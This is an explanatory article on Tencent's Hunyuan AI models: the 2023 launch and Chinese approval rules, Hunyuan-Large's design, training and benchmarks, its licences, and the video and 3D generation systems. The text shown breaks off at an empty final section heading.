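# Tencent Hunyuan, 2023–2025: The Model Family, Hunyuan-Large and the Yuanbao Assistant

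## How Hunyuan was launched, approved and put into Tencent's products

Hunyuan is a family of artificial intelligence models that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, opened to outside users in September 2023. Tencent is based in Shenzhen. It publishes video games, sells cloud computing and owns WeChat, the messaging and payments app called Weixin in mainland China. It was China's most valuable company at the time of the launch (Cao, 2023, *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*). The word *hunyuan* means the origin of all things, something without limit. Tencent said it chose the name because it wanted a model with the widest range of uses (Tencent, 2023, *Generative AI for Business Center Stage*).

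The range is now wide enough to cause confusion. Tencent Cloud's *Tencent HY* lists text, image, video and 3D models under one name, but users get access to them in different ways. Tencent keeps its closed text models on its own servers. Customers send text to them through an API, which lets one program call another, and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. The September 2023 model worked this way. Tencent has also published text models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it and test it. The licence can still set limits. According to *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead*, the licence for Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, excludes developers in the European Union. Tencent also has open video models, whose release TechNode covered in *Tencent launches and open sources Hunyuan video generation model* (2024), and open 3D models, for which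 it also runs a hosted creation tool (Tencent, 2025).

Yuanbao, which Tencent launched in May 2024, is a consumer assistant app, not a model. It can run on Hunyuan and, since February 2025, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A good or bad answer in Yuanbao is therefore evidence about Hunyuan only if one knows which model produced it.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and puts out, often a word or part of one. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, so the model uses only some of its parameters, the activated parameters, for each token. Hy3, a Hunyuan text model from July 2026, has 295 billion parameters and activates 21 billion, about 7 per cent, according to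 Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*. Hy4 preview, which followed in August, has 770 billion and activates 49 billion, according to Tencent. A diffusion model produces images, videos or shapes by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

### The launch for companies

The Hunyuan name is older than the 2023 model. In *分钟级大模型应用搭建加速企业智能化创新*, a presentation from Tencent's cloud business, 王 dates a trillion-parameter Hunyuan language model to 2021–22. In February 2023, Reuters reported that Tencent had formed a team to build a chatbot like ChatGPT, with the working name HunyuanAide (Ye, 2023). By August, Tencent's employees could try chatbots and image generation, according to TechNode's *Tencent begins AI model beta tests* (2023).

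On 7 September 2023, at its annual cloud summit in Shenzhen, Tencent opened Hunyuan to companies in China. They could call it through an API on Tencent Cloud or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Tencent's launch release said the model had over 100 billion parameters and was trained on over two trillion tokens of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Quartz's *Tencent's ChatGPT clone has a linguistic leg up* (2023). Outsiders could not check Tencent's figures because the company kept the weights and training data private.

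Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, said on stage that Hunyuan had beaten GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the Chinese university entrance exam. China Daily reported a similar claim for long Chinese texts and certain mathematics problems. Quartz reported that Hunyuan scored 86.918 on a Chinese language-understanding benchmark, against 86.685 for an Alibaba model, but Tencent had used the name for an earlier language model, and the score alone does not establish which Hunyuan earned it. Seven weeks later, Tencent's headline comparison was with an older and weaker OpenAI model. TechNode's *Tencent claims Hunyuan AI model surpasses GPT-3.5 in Chinese in recent upgrade* (2023) reports that claim. The September claims about GPT-4 are best read as claims about particular tasks.

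Tencent also said that Hunyuan made things up less often than other models. Such fabrications, or hallucinations, are fluent statements with no basis in fact, and they were the main worry of companies thinking of putting a chatbot in front of customers. Reports of the claim disagree on the baseline:

| Account | Reduction in fabrications | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz, quoting Jiang | 30–50% | common open-source models |
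| Tencent Cloud Developer | 30–50% | leading open-source models |
| Ye, for Reuters | 30% | Llama 2 |
| Gao | 30–50% | ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 |
| Cui | at least 30% | no baseline |

The closest source to the original claim is Jiang's own statement that, compared with the open-source models then common on the market, Tencent's method "effectively reduces the hallucination rate by 30 to 50 percent". Tencent Cloud Developer's *What Is Tencent's Hunyuan LLM and How Is It Shaping AI Applications?*, a summary of an article from Tencent's own cloud unit, makes the same claim and attributes the gain to changes in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use* (Ye, 2023) compares Hunyuan with Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model that summer, so it looks like a narrower form of the same claim. Gao's comparison with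 ChatGPT, in *China's tech giant Tencent releases a large language model Hunyuan*, is probably a mistake, because OpenAI had not opened the models behind ChatGPT. It would have been an easy mistake to make, since Jiang compared Hunyuan with OpenAI's models on other points at the same event. Cui, in *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan*, reported the figure without naming a model for comparison, and Tencent's English release doesn't include the figure.

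Quartz tried to verify the number and could not. Whatever the baseline, nobody could check it without a test set, a list of the rival models and a rule for what counts as a fabrication. The closest independent evidence came two years later, when *A new in-depth report of AI large language models hallucination control* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong, ranked 37 models. Hunyuan-T1 scored 65 overall, level with DeepSeek-V3 and two points behind GPT-4o, and Hunyuan-TurboS scored 60. Llama 3.3, a descendant of Llama 2, came second to last with 45. These results point in the same direction as Jiang's claim, but they cover different models from a different year and cannot confirm a percentage from 2023.

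### When the public could first use it

Ordinary users did not get access to Hunyuan at the September summit, though some coverage suggests they did. Tencent had announced a chatbot in an online post the day before, but at the summit it gave no timetable for opening access to individuals, according to Global Times' *Tencent launches large language model ‘Hunyuan’ amid global generative AI frenzy* (2023). Cao reported that the chatbot's public debut was on hold.

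On 15 September Tencent said that a public launch would follow regulatory approval, but the coverage doesn't make clear whether the approval had already come. One printing of Reuters' *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval* (2023) said Tencent would launch "after receiving regulatory approval", which could mean that it already had approval or was still waiting. Another printing said it was still waiting. According to TechNode's October report, Tencent got approval for a public chatbot within days of the September debut. The first public function with a firm date is an image generator, which Tencent opened to everyone on 26 October 2023, so the public first used Hunyuan between mid-September and that day.

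### The approval procedure

Tencent needed approval because of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued them in July, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 2 limits the measures to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. This exemption was a concession, since an April draft would have covered the research stage, according to Newsio's *Tencent releases AI model for businesses as competition in China heats up* (2023), a repost of a CNBC interview with Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business.

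Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (translated by Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023, in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*) to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase is open to interpretation, but Chinese companies have treated a chatbot open to everyone as a clear case.

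Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Tencent's home province, sets out the steps. For the algorithm filing, a company submits a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety and a description for publication, covering how the algorithm works and what it is for. The filing of the model itself is heavier:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects the form.
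2. It runs its own evaluation and assembles a file with the security assessment, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives the officials test accounts, some with its added content filter switched on and some without, so they can see what the bare model produces.
4. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and applies again.
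5. The national CAC repeats both checks and, if satisfied, issues a filing number.

The guide links to a CAC list from April 2024, so it describes the procedure some time after Tencent's approval, and the 2023 version may have been less developed. But it shows that what Chinese officials call a filing is in practice a licence. A company that builds a public service on somebody else's approved model only has to register it, without the security assessment.

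Article 4 of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". They must not generate material that incites the overthrow of the state or the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false and harmful information. Providers must also act against discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age and health, and must respect intellectual property.

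The regulators eased one part of these duties and tightened another between the draft and the final version. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. Duan and colleagues point out that the final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The regulators tightened the political requirements by adding the words on national security and the national image, according to *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, a University of Tokyo discussion paper by 伊藤 and 高口 (2024). A company in Tencent's position could tolerate some fabrications, but it needed a model that would refuse improper questions. Tencent advertised this ability and, by Gao's account, claimed a 20 per cent higher refusal rate on such questions.

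A service for companies could open first because Article 2 exempts services that are not offered to the public. A bank that tests Hunyuan internally offers nothing to the public, and neither does Tencent by supplying the bank. But if the bank puts a Hunyuan chatbot on its public website, the rules apply. Not all companies relied on the exemption. 伊藤 and 高口 counted 117 filed models by March 2024 and noted that Huawei had filed one although it sold only to businesses.

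### Fifty connected products

Tencent itself was Hunyuan's largest early user. At the launch, it said it had connected the model to 50 of its own products. In Tencent Meeting, its video-conferencing service, an assistant took plain-language instructions, found what participants had said on a point and wrote the minutes shortly after the call. In Tencent Docs, Hunyuan drafted standard documents with one click, wrote spreadsheet formulas from a description and drew charts from tables. Tencent also used it to make advertisements and, inside the company, to help programmers write code and help support staff answer customers. Tencent also listed Weixin Search, WeChat's search function, among the 50 products but did not describe in its release what Hunyuan did there.

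"Connected" was a loose term, since Tencent Cloud Developer described the 50 applications as being in testing and early production use, with some Docs functions still in beta. Two weeks after the launch, in its account of the summit, Tencent described ten of its own applications as fully AI-enabled, including Meeting, Docs and WeCom, its workplace messaging app. By 26 October, more than 180 applications were connected. Because the count more than tripled in seven weeks, it probably measures how easily a Tencent team could call the model, and it doesn't show how many people used the result.

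### Business tools first

Tong said Tencent started with companies because a general chatbot does not know a firm's products, so the firm has to add its own data, which it wants kept private. Another reason was the shortage of advanced chips in China caused by American export controls. Tong told CNBC that companies were responding by "focusing on specific use cases, building models of the appropriate size". Meeting and Docs already had users who clearly needed summaries and drafts, and an error in meeting minutes does less damage than a political answer from a public chatbot under Tencent's name.

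The strategy was also partly a matter of timing. Tencent had formed a chatbot team in February and announced a chatbot on the eve of the launch, which suggests that it wanted a consumer product too, but in early September it was not yet free to release one. Its cloud business also did not depend on Hunyuan being the best model available. Tencent Cloud hosted more than 20 open models, including Llama 2, and Tong said in the same interview that many customers would do better to train an open-source model on their own data. Offering other models protected Tencent if Hunyuan was late or mediocre, but it also weakens the argument that business customers needed Hunyuan.

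Regulation explains little of why Tencent trailed its rivals. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023, six months before Hunyuan, and Alibaba unveiled Tongyi Qianwen in April. But Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to everyone until the week before Tencent's summit, after the CAC's first approvals, and Tencent received its own approval within weeks. Tencent was behind in development, and in the meantime Baidu could learn from a limited release. The delay probably mattered little among business customers, since Tencent was selling to firms that already used its cloud and office software. It mattered more in the consumer market, where Yuanbao appeared more than eight months after Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to the public.

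## How Hunyuan-Large was built, tested and released

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, fourteen months after it opened the first Hunyuan model to companies. This time it published the weights, along with a technical report. *Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose the model's size, prepared its training text, arranged its experts and tested the result.

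Tencent released Hunyuan-Large openly but kept a larger model closed. It had begun training the larger model, an MoE with about a trillion parameters, in November 2023. This was a newer model than the trillion-parameter Hunyuan of 2021–22. It became Tencent's flagship in February 2024 and later powered Yuanbao. The team first tried Hunyuan-Large's mix of shared and specialised experts in this larger model.

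### Choosing the size

For a fixed amount of computing, a bigger model has to make do with less training text. To find the best balance, Sun and colleagues first worked out what a training run costs:

C ≈ 9.59ND + 2.3 × 10⁸D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of activated parameters and D the number of training tokens. The usual rule for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, is C = 6ND. The team changed it to account for long sequences and the selective use of experts. At Hunyuan-Large's size, the second term adds about 0.05 per cent. In the smallest test models, with 10 million activated parameters, it is more than twice the first term, so leaving it out would have distorted the results.

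The team trained a series of MoE models with between 10 million and 1 billion activated parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, to find the best model size for each level of compute. After correcting for batch size (the number of tokens a model processes between two updates), it found that the best number of activated parameters grows as C to the power 0.53 and the best number of tokens as C to the power 0.50, where C is compute. With four times the compute, both numbers roughly double.

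For Tencent's compute budget, the curves put the optimum at 58.1 billion activated parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Tencent chose 52 billion parameters and about 7 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12 per cent more. The team argued that the curve is nearly flat around the optimum, so a slightly smaller model trained on more text should do about as well. A smaller model also takes less compute to run.

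The weak point is that the tests were much smaller than the real run. The largest test could have used only about 10²¹ operations, so Tencent extrapolated by a factor of roughly 3,500. The curves also don't cover how many experts to use, a choice that brought the total to 389 billion parameters.

### Making the training text

Nearly 1.5 trillion of the 7 trillion tokens were synthetic, which means that other AI models wrote them. The team wanted extra material where natural text was thin or uneven, mainly mathematics, programming, rarely covered subjects and text of high educational value. It produced this material in four steps:

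1. Models turned web pages, code, books and online questions and answers into instructions, meaning questions or tasks. The team varied the prompts to get different subjects, styles and levels of difficulty.
2. The team had the instructions rewritten to be clearer and harder, and added more of them in thinly covered fields.
3. Specialised models of several sizes wrote the answers.
4. A critique model weeded out poor pairs of instruction and answer. For questions with a definite answer, the team also generated several answers and checked whether they agreed.

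The last check catches careless errors, but it can't catch a mistake that the answering model makes every time. Outsiders can't repeat the process because Tencent named neither the models that wrote the synthetic text nor the sources of the other 5.5 trillion tokens, as *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead* points out.

Tencent also added 28,000 tokens for Chinese to a 100,000-token vocabulary from OpenAI. The average token then covered 3.13 characters, compared with 2.78 for the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, so the same number of tokens held about 13 per cent more text.

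### Experts, memory and learning rates

Hunyuan-Large has 64 layers. In each one, every token passes through a shared expert, meant for knowledge common to all text, and through whichever of 16 specialised experts a router scores highest for that token. The published totals are 389 billion parameters with all 17 experts and 52 billion with the two used for each token. If all the experts are the same size, these totals imply that each accounts for about 22 billion parameters across the 64 layers, and the rest of the model for about 7 billion.

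The router can send too many tokens to one expert, leaving other chips idle while the busiest one finishes. Developers therefore usually cap the number of tokens each expert can process in a training step and discard the rest. Tencent instead reassigned the excess tokens, a method it named recycle routing. Suppose each expert can take two tokens, and the router sends tokens A, B and D to Expert 1. A and B fill it. Under the usual method, no specialised expert processes D in that layer, and the model learns less from it. With recycle routing, D goes to a random expert that still has room, such as Expert 4. That expert is probably not the best one for D, but the team judged this better than losing the token. Tencent did not report how many tokens it reassigned or how much the method improved the finished model.

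Another change reduced the memory needed to run the model. While a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache grows with the length of the text. In a standard design with 80 attention heads, the parts of a layer that use information from earlier tokens, each head has its own keys and values. The memory needed per token is proportional to 4 × 80, because each of the 80 heads stores two kinds of number at two bytes each. Hunyuan-Large's heads share eight sets of keys and values, and each pair of neighbouring layers shares one cache, which halves the remaining memory. The result is proportional to 2 × 8, or 16, which is 5 per cent of the standard design's 320. This is the basis for Tencent's figure of a 95 per cent saving. Compared with a model whose heads already share keys and values in this way, the saving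 is half.

The team also trained the two kinds of expert at different speeds. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. A shared expert sees every token in a batch, while a specialised expert sees about a sixteenth of them, so its updates rest on less evidence and should usually be smaller. Sun and colleagues took the best rate for each batch size from an existing formula:

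ε(B) = 2ε_max / (√(B_noise/B) + √(B/B_noise))

Here B is the batch size, and B_noise is the batch size at which the best learning rate reaches its peak, ε_max. The paper gives the ratio ε(B)/ε(B/16) as about 0.31 and reports that the specialised experts' learning rate was lowered accordingly. These statements conflict, because that ratio would make the specialised experts' rate about three times the shared expert's. The fraction is almost certainly upside down. Inverted, it sets the specialised experts' rate at 31 per cent of the shared expert's, which matches the formula when the batch is about a quarter of B_noise.

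### From raw model to assistant

For the last 5 per cent of the main training run, Tencent cut the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and used its best text. It then trained the model to handle long inputs in two stages, first of 32,000 tokens and then of 256,000. Each of these stages used only about 10 billion tokens, a quarter from long books and code and the rest from text of ordinary length.

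The team then post-trained this base model to work as an assistant, producing the instruct version. They collected more than 10 million instructions, filtered them with rules, a critique model and human reviewers, and trained the model on just over a million examples. Next they used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. Some pairs of answers came from a prepared dataset. For others, Hunyuan-Large generated several answers and a second model picked the best and the worst.

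### What the scores show

Tencent's main rival in the tests was Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

| Test | Version | Hunyuan-Large | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | base | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | base | 69.8 | 53.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | base | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | base | 72.6 | 73.4 |
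| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | base | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| MATH | instruct | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | instruct | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | instruct | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | instruct | 42.4 | 51.1 |

Hunyuan-Large beat Llama 3.1 405B on 8 of the 11 base tests and 7 of the 10 instruct tests for which Tencent published scores for both models. That is a strong result for a model that activates about an eighth as many parameters per token, although running it still requires keeping all 389 billion in memory. *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead* reports a more favorable count, first place on 15 of 19 base tests. But Tencent had no Llama 3.1 405B score for eight of the 19, including all four Chinese tests, and seven of the 15 wins came from those eight.

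Hunyuan-Large beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU but lost on the harder MMLU-Pro. On GPQA it trailed by almost nine points and also fell below the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 46.7. Its lead in MATH shrank from 16 points to under four after both models were post-trained. Part of the base model's lead therefore probably came from the synthetic questions and answers, which trained it early on the kind of task that other models are trained on later. The technical report also describes no step for removing test questions from the training text, so some of the scores may reflect earlier exposure to those questions. The team did not report training runs that left out one ingredient at a time, which would have shown how much the data, the routing and the learning rates each contributed.

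Tencent ran the comparison itself and chose the rivals. It treated them fairly in one respect, by using the better of each rival's published score and its own measurement. The tables omit Alibaba's Qwen2.5, although the report cites it. The largest open Qwen2.5 model had 72 billion parameters, close to the Llama 70B that Tencent included. On the model's download page, Tencent claimed the best performance on MMLU-Pro, but the table directly below shows Llama scoring higher. The page also shows a score of 60.2 from the public leaderboard of TIGER-Lab, the group behind MMLU-Pro. This score is identical to Tencent's own, so it may be a copy and is weak evidence of an independent test.

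The long-text results are also mixed. On RULER, a public test, the instruct version was slightly behind Llama 70B up to 64,000 tokens and three points ahead between 64,000 and 128,000. It led at every reported length on LV-Eval, another public test, for which Tencent replaced the original scoring with grading by a language model. Its widest lead, 85 to 69, came on a test that Tencent wrote. No published result goes beyond 128,000 tokens, the instruct version's limit, and the advertised 256,000 applies to the base model.

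Tencent called Hunyuan-Large the largest open-source MoE model based on the Transformer, the standard language-model design, but this was wrong by total parameters. Snowflake, an American data company, had released Arctic in April 2024 with 480 billion parameters, and Google's experimental Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion. Hunyuan-Large activates about three times as many parameters per token as Arctic, which activates 17 billion, but Tencent did not limit its claim to activated parameters. Arctic also has a dense network beside its experts, which does a similar job to Hunyuan-Large's shared expert, the one that processes every token. Arctic's hybrid design is therefore a weak reason to exclude it from the comparison.

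### How open the model is

Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where Tencent lists them under its own licence. The licence excludes everyone in the European Union, including students who want to run the model for a thesis. It also limits free use to developers with fewer than 100 million monthly users, which affects only a few very large companies, some of them Tencent's competitors.

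Tencent kept this kind of licence for later models. The licence for its video model, dated 3 December 2024, also excludes the United Kingdom and South Korea, as does the licence for an image model (Tencent, 2025). ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists the image licence as "source-available", not open source. In *License...?*, Hugging Face user CyborgPaloma complained that a later Hunyuan licence forbids using the work to improve anyone else's models. If such a ban covers outputs, a developer cannot use a Hunyuan model to write training data for a rival model, although model-written data made up a fifth of Hunyuan-Large's own training text.

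Hunyuan-Large is an open-weights model. People in the permitted territory can run it, inspect it, train it further and check its scores, but they can't rebuild it because Tencent did not release the training data. It also isn't open source by the usual definition, which rules out restrictions on who may use the software.

### The models that followed

Other developers soon overtook Hunyuan-Large. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open MoE model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them activated. Tencent did not offer its next flagship models for download. T1, released in March 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Hunyuan 2.0 followed in December 2025 with 406 billion parameters, 32 billion of them activated. TechNode (2025) reported that customers could use it through Tencent Cloud's API.

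Tencent returned to open weights for its main text model in April 2026 with a preview of Hy3, its first major model update since it overhauled its AI leadership, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists that preview under another of Tencent's custom licences. For the full Hy3 in July, Tencent switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. Hy4 has the same licence. Tencent launched it on 4 November and released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Hy4 has twice as many parameters as Hunyuan-Large but activates slightly fewer. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes the August preview as having 256 specialised experts, with eight of them and one shared expert processing each token.

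Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ranked Hy4 fourth among open-weight models and 13th of 33 overall on practical tasks, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026). The open-weight models ahead of it were Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, all Chinese. In Tencent's blind test with 213 finance professionals, Hy4 beat models from all three families, though it led DeepSeek's by only 3.04 to 2.97. The Vals ranking is the better guide to general ability because Tencent didn't choose the tasks or the competitors.

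Outside rankings matter more now that Tencent publishes fewer familiar benchmark scores. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) covers a public question session on 21 November, where the Hunyuan team said it no longer tries to top leaderboards. The team has stopped reporting GPQA Diamond, the test on which Hunyuan-Large did worst against Llama, because leading models now score close to the maximum. That is a fair reason, but leaving out the score makes Hy4 harder to compare with older models.

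Users also asked whether Hunyuan could catch up with the best models while restrictions limit its supply of advanced chips. The team answered that it was making the most of the resources it had and that its next model would be much larger. Both can be true if most of the added parameters are in experts that are inactive for any given token. Under the 2024 formula, training compute depends on activated parameters, so Tencent could again raise the total parameter count without much more computation per token, but it would need more memory to hold the model.

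## How the open video and 3D models work

Tencent released Hunyuan3D 1.0, its first open 3D model, in the same month as Hunyuan-Large. HunyuanVideo, which turns a written prompt into a clip of about five seconds, followed in December 2024. It has 13 billion parameters, more than any other open video model at the time, according to the Hunyuan team's technical report, *HunyuanVideo* (2024).

### Preparing the clips

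The team cut raw footage into single shots, dropped near-duplicates and sorted the rest into about 10,000 concepts to balance the subjects. Filters then removed blurred or nearly motionless clips and those with too much text on screen. The filters grew stricter as training moved from 65-frame clips at 256 × 256 pixels to 129-frame clips at 720 × 1280. For the last round, human annotators picked about a million clips with attractive images and convincing motion.

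The model learns from captions to connect words with moving pictures. Tencent built a captioning model that describes each clip under seven headings, including background, lighting and type of shot. A separate classifier recognises 14 camera movements, such as zooming in or panning left, so that users can ask for them. The team varied the length and order of the captions to prepare the model for different kinds of prompt.

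Tencent used smaller models to choose HunyuanVideo's size, as it did for Hunyuan-Large. It extrapolated much less this time, because HunyuanVideo has only about twice as many parameters as the largest test model. The video curves imply that the best use of four times the compute is to train a model with about 1.7 times the parameters on about 2.4 times the tokens, so extra compute should go mostly into more footage.

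### From prompt to video

Generation has four steps:

1. Hunyuan-Large rewrites the user's prompt in the style of the training captions.
2. A language model that also understands images converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning. A second model adds a summary of the whole prompt.
3. A transformer starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a compressed video that fits the prompt.
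4. A decoder expands the compressed video into frames.

The transformer learns the third step by a method called flow matching. In training, the team mixes a compressed clip x₁ with noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the clip at t = 1. The transformer receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. To generate a new video, the model starts from noise and follows its predictions, usually for 50 steps. Most of the change happens early, so Tencent puts half of the steps in the noisiest eighth of the path.

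### What five seconds cost

The encoder compresses video clips for training. In a clip of 129 frames at 720 × 1280, a little over five seconds at 24 frames a second, it keeps the first frame separate and packs each following group of four into one, which leaves 33 time positions. It also divides height and width by eight, to 90 and 160. Each remaining position holds 16 numbers, compared with three colour values for each original pixel. This reduces the clip from about 357 million numbers to 7.6 million.

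The transformer then groups neighbouring positions into tokens. *Training-Free Efficient Video Generation via Dynamic Token Carving* (2025) gives dimensions for a slightly shorter clip that imply two-by-two groups. The 129-frame clip therefore becomes 33 × 45 × 80 tokens, or 118,800 in total.

This still takes a lot of computation because the model compares every token with every other, a calculation called attention. One round takes 118,800², or about 14 billion, comparisons. With 24 attention heads in each of 60 layers, over 50 steps, the total is about 10¹⁵. Doubling the clip's length doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the number of comparisons.

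In *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a five-second clip took 945 seconds to generate on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and that attention accounted for 800 of those seconds. Much of this computation was unnecessary because, on average, 70 per cent of a token's attention went to a nearby region containing under 16 per cent of all tokens. When they limited attention to such regions, the time fell to 685 seconds without retraining and to 268 seconds after further training.

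Tencent built on this method in HunyuanVideo 1.5, an 8.3-billion-parameter model released in November 2025. According to *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), it can generate a five-second 720p clip with 13.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card has. On eight data-centre chips, generating the same clip took 28 seconds, and a ten-second clip took 97 seconds. Tencent's version of the shortcut reduced the time for the ten-second clip to 58 seconds.

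### How people rated the videos

Tencent tested the original HunyuanVideo against five closed rivals. It wrote 1,533 prompts, generated one video per prompt rather than picking the best of several, and had 60 professional evaluators judge the results.

| Model | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 61.8% | 66.5% | 95.7% | 41.3% |
| Chinese model A | 62.6% | 61.7% | 95.6% | 37.7% |
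| Chinese model B | 60.1% | 62.9% | 97.7% | 37.5% |
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha | 47.7% | 54.7% | 97.5% | 27.4% |
| Luma 1.6 | 57.6% | 44.2% | 94.1% | 24.8% |
| Chinese model C | 48.4% | 47.2% | 96.3% | 24.6% |

HunyuanVideo came first overall because of its motion, though it ranked second at following the prompt and fourth on visual quality. Its overall lead of 3.6 points is about twice the standard error for a sample of this size, if each video counts once, so the lead is probably real but small. Outsiders can't repeat the full comparison because Tencent did not name the three Chinese models, two of which were HunyuanVideo's closest competitors.

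Tencent's results for HunyuanVideo 1.5 are easier to check because it named the rivals. In its own test, with 300 prompts and more than 100 assessors, the model won more comparisons than it lost against Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Kling 2.1 Master and ByteDance's Seedance Pro, by margins of 17, 13 and 11 percentage points. It lost to Google's Veo 3 by 10 points. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, an early 2026 ranking based on people's votes between pairs of videos, only partly supports these results. HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked 23rd of 33 with a score of 1171, clearly ahead of Wan 2.2 at 1130, level with Kling at 1168 and slightly behind Seedance at 1192.

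### Shape first, then paint

A 3D object for a game usually consists of a mesh, a surface made of small flat faces, and a texture, an image that wraps around it. Developers have far fewer 3D objects than pictures to train on, and the largest public collection had about 10 million, according to *Hunyuan3D 1.0* (2024). Tencent's first 3D system therefore relied on a model already trained to generate images. It generated images of the object from six sides and then reconstructed the shape from them, in about 10 seconds for the small version and 25 for the standard one.

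All six drawings showed the object from level with it, so none showed the top, and a bulb of garlic came out flat where it should have had a dent. Tencent reduced the problem by also giving the reconstruction model the user's original picture. With the wrong settings, the drawing model also copied the logo on the front of a cup onto the back.

*Hunyuan3D 2.0* (2025) describes a system that generates the shape directly and then paints it. Each task is easier to learn separately, and the painting model can also work on an artist's handmade mesh. Inconsistencies between the painted views can still spoil the colours, but they no longer affect the shape.

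An encoder samples points from the surface of each 3D training object, with extra points along edges and corners, and compresses them into at most 3,072 tokens. A diffusion model learns to produce such tokens from a single picture, using the same flow matching method as HunyuanVideo. A decoder then estimates how far each point in a 3D grid lies from the surface, with opposite signs for inside and outside. A standard algorithm builds a mesh of triangles along the surface, where the distance is zero.

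To cover as much of the object as possible, the software starts with four fixed viewpoints and keeps adding whichever one reveals the most unpainted surface, until it has 8 to 12. The painting model, which Tencent adapted from the open image generator Stable Diffusion 2, paints these views together so that they match. The software removes shadows from the user's picture beforehand, since they would become part of the texture. Finally, it projects the painted views onto the mesh and fills any gaps with a weighted average of nearby colours.

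The measured gains are uneven. The encoder and decoder reproduced shapes with a 93.6 per cent overlap in volume between original and copy, compared with 88.4 per cent for the best rival. This measures compression, not how well the system generates new objects. On four measures of how well new shapes matched the input, Hunyuan3D 2.0 led on two, by tiny margins such as 0.2519 to 0.2516, and came second on the others. For textured objects it led on all four measures, again narrowly on most. Tencent did not name the three closed systems in these tests. It also asked 50 volunteers to judge 300 results and reported that they preferred its system.

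### What a game studio must still repair

None of these tests measured whether the mesh was usable in a game. Hunyuan3D 2.0 produces dense meshes that need simplifying before a game can draw them quickly. The surfaces also need checking, because a single picture doesn't show the back of an object and the model has to infer it. Where a deep fold hides part of the surface from every viewpoint, the averaged colours can't reproduce a real pattern.

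Characters need the most work. The generated model is static, so an animator has to build a skeleton and attach the model's surface to it. Tencent's Hunyuan3D-Studio has tools for this and for simplifying meshes, but automatic tools across the industry have not solved the problem. 雷 (2026), in *AI 3D，等一个Seedance时刻*, explains that a character can look realistic but have badly arranged polygons around the shoulders or knees, which make its limbs twist or pass through each other when it moves. Small corrections are also difficult, since a request for a different weapon may change the character's pose.

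Studios can still save time. Meshy, a 3D start-up, says its tools helped the games company 37 Interactive cut modelling from five days to about two and a half on some casual and mobile games. That is a vendor's figure for simpler games, but halving the time is plausible if the software makes the first draft and artists repair it.

### Later versions and their rivals

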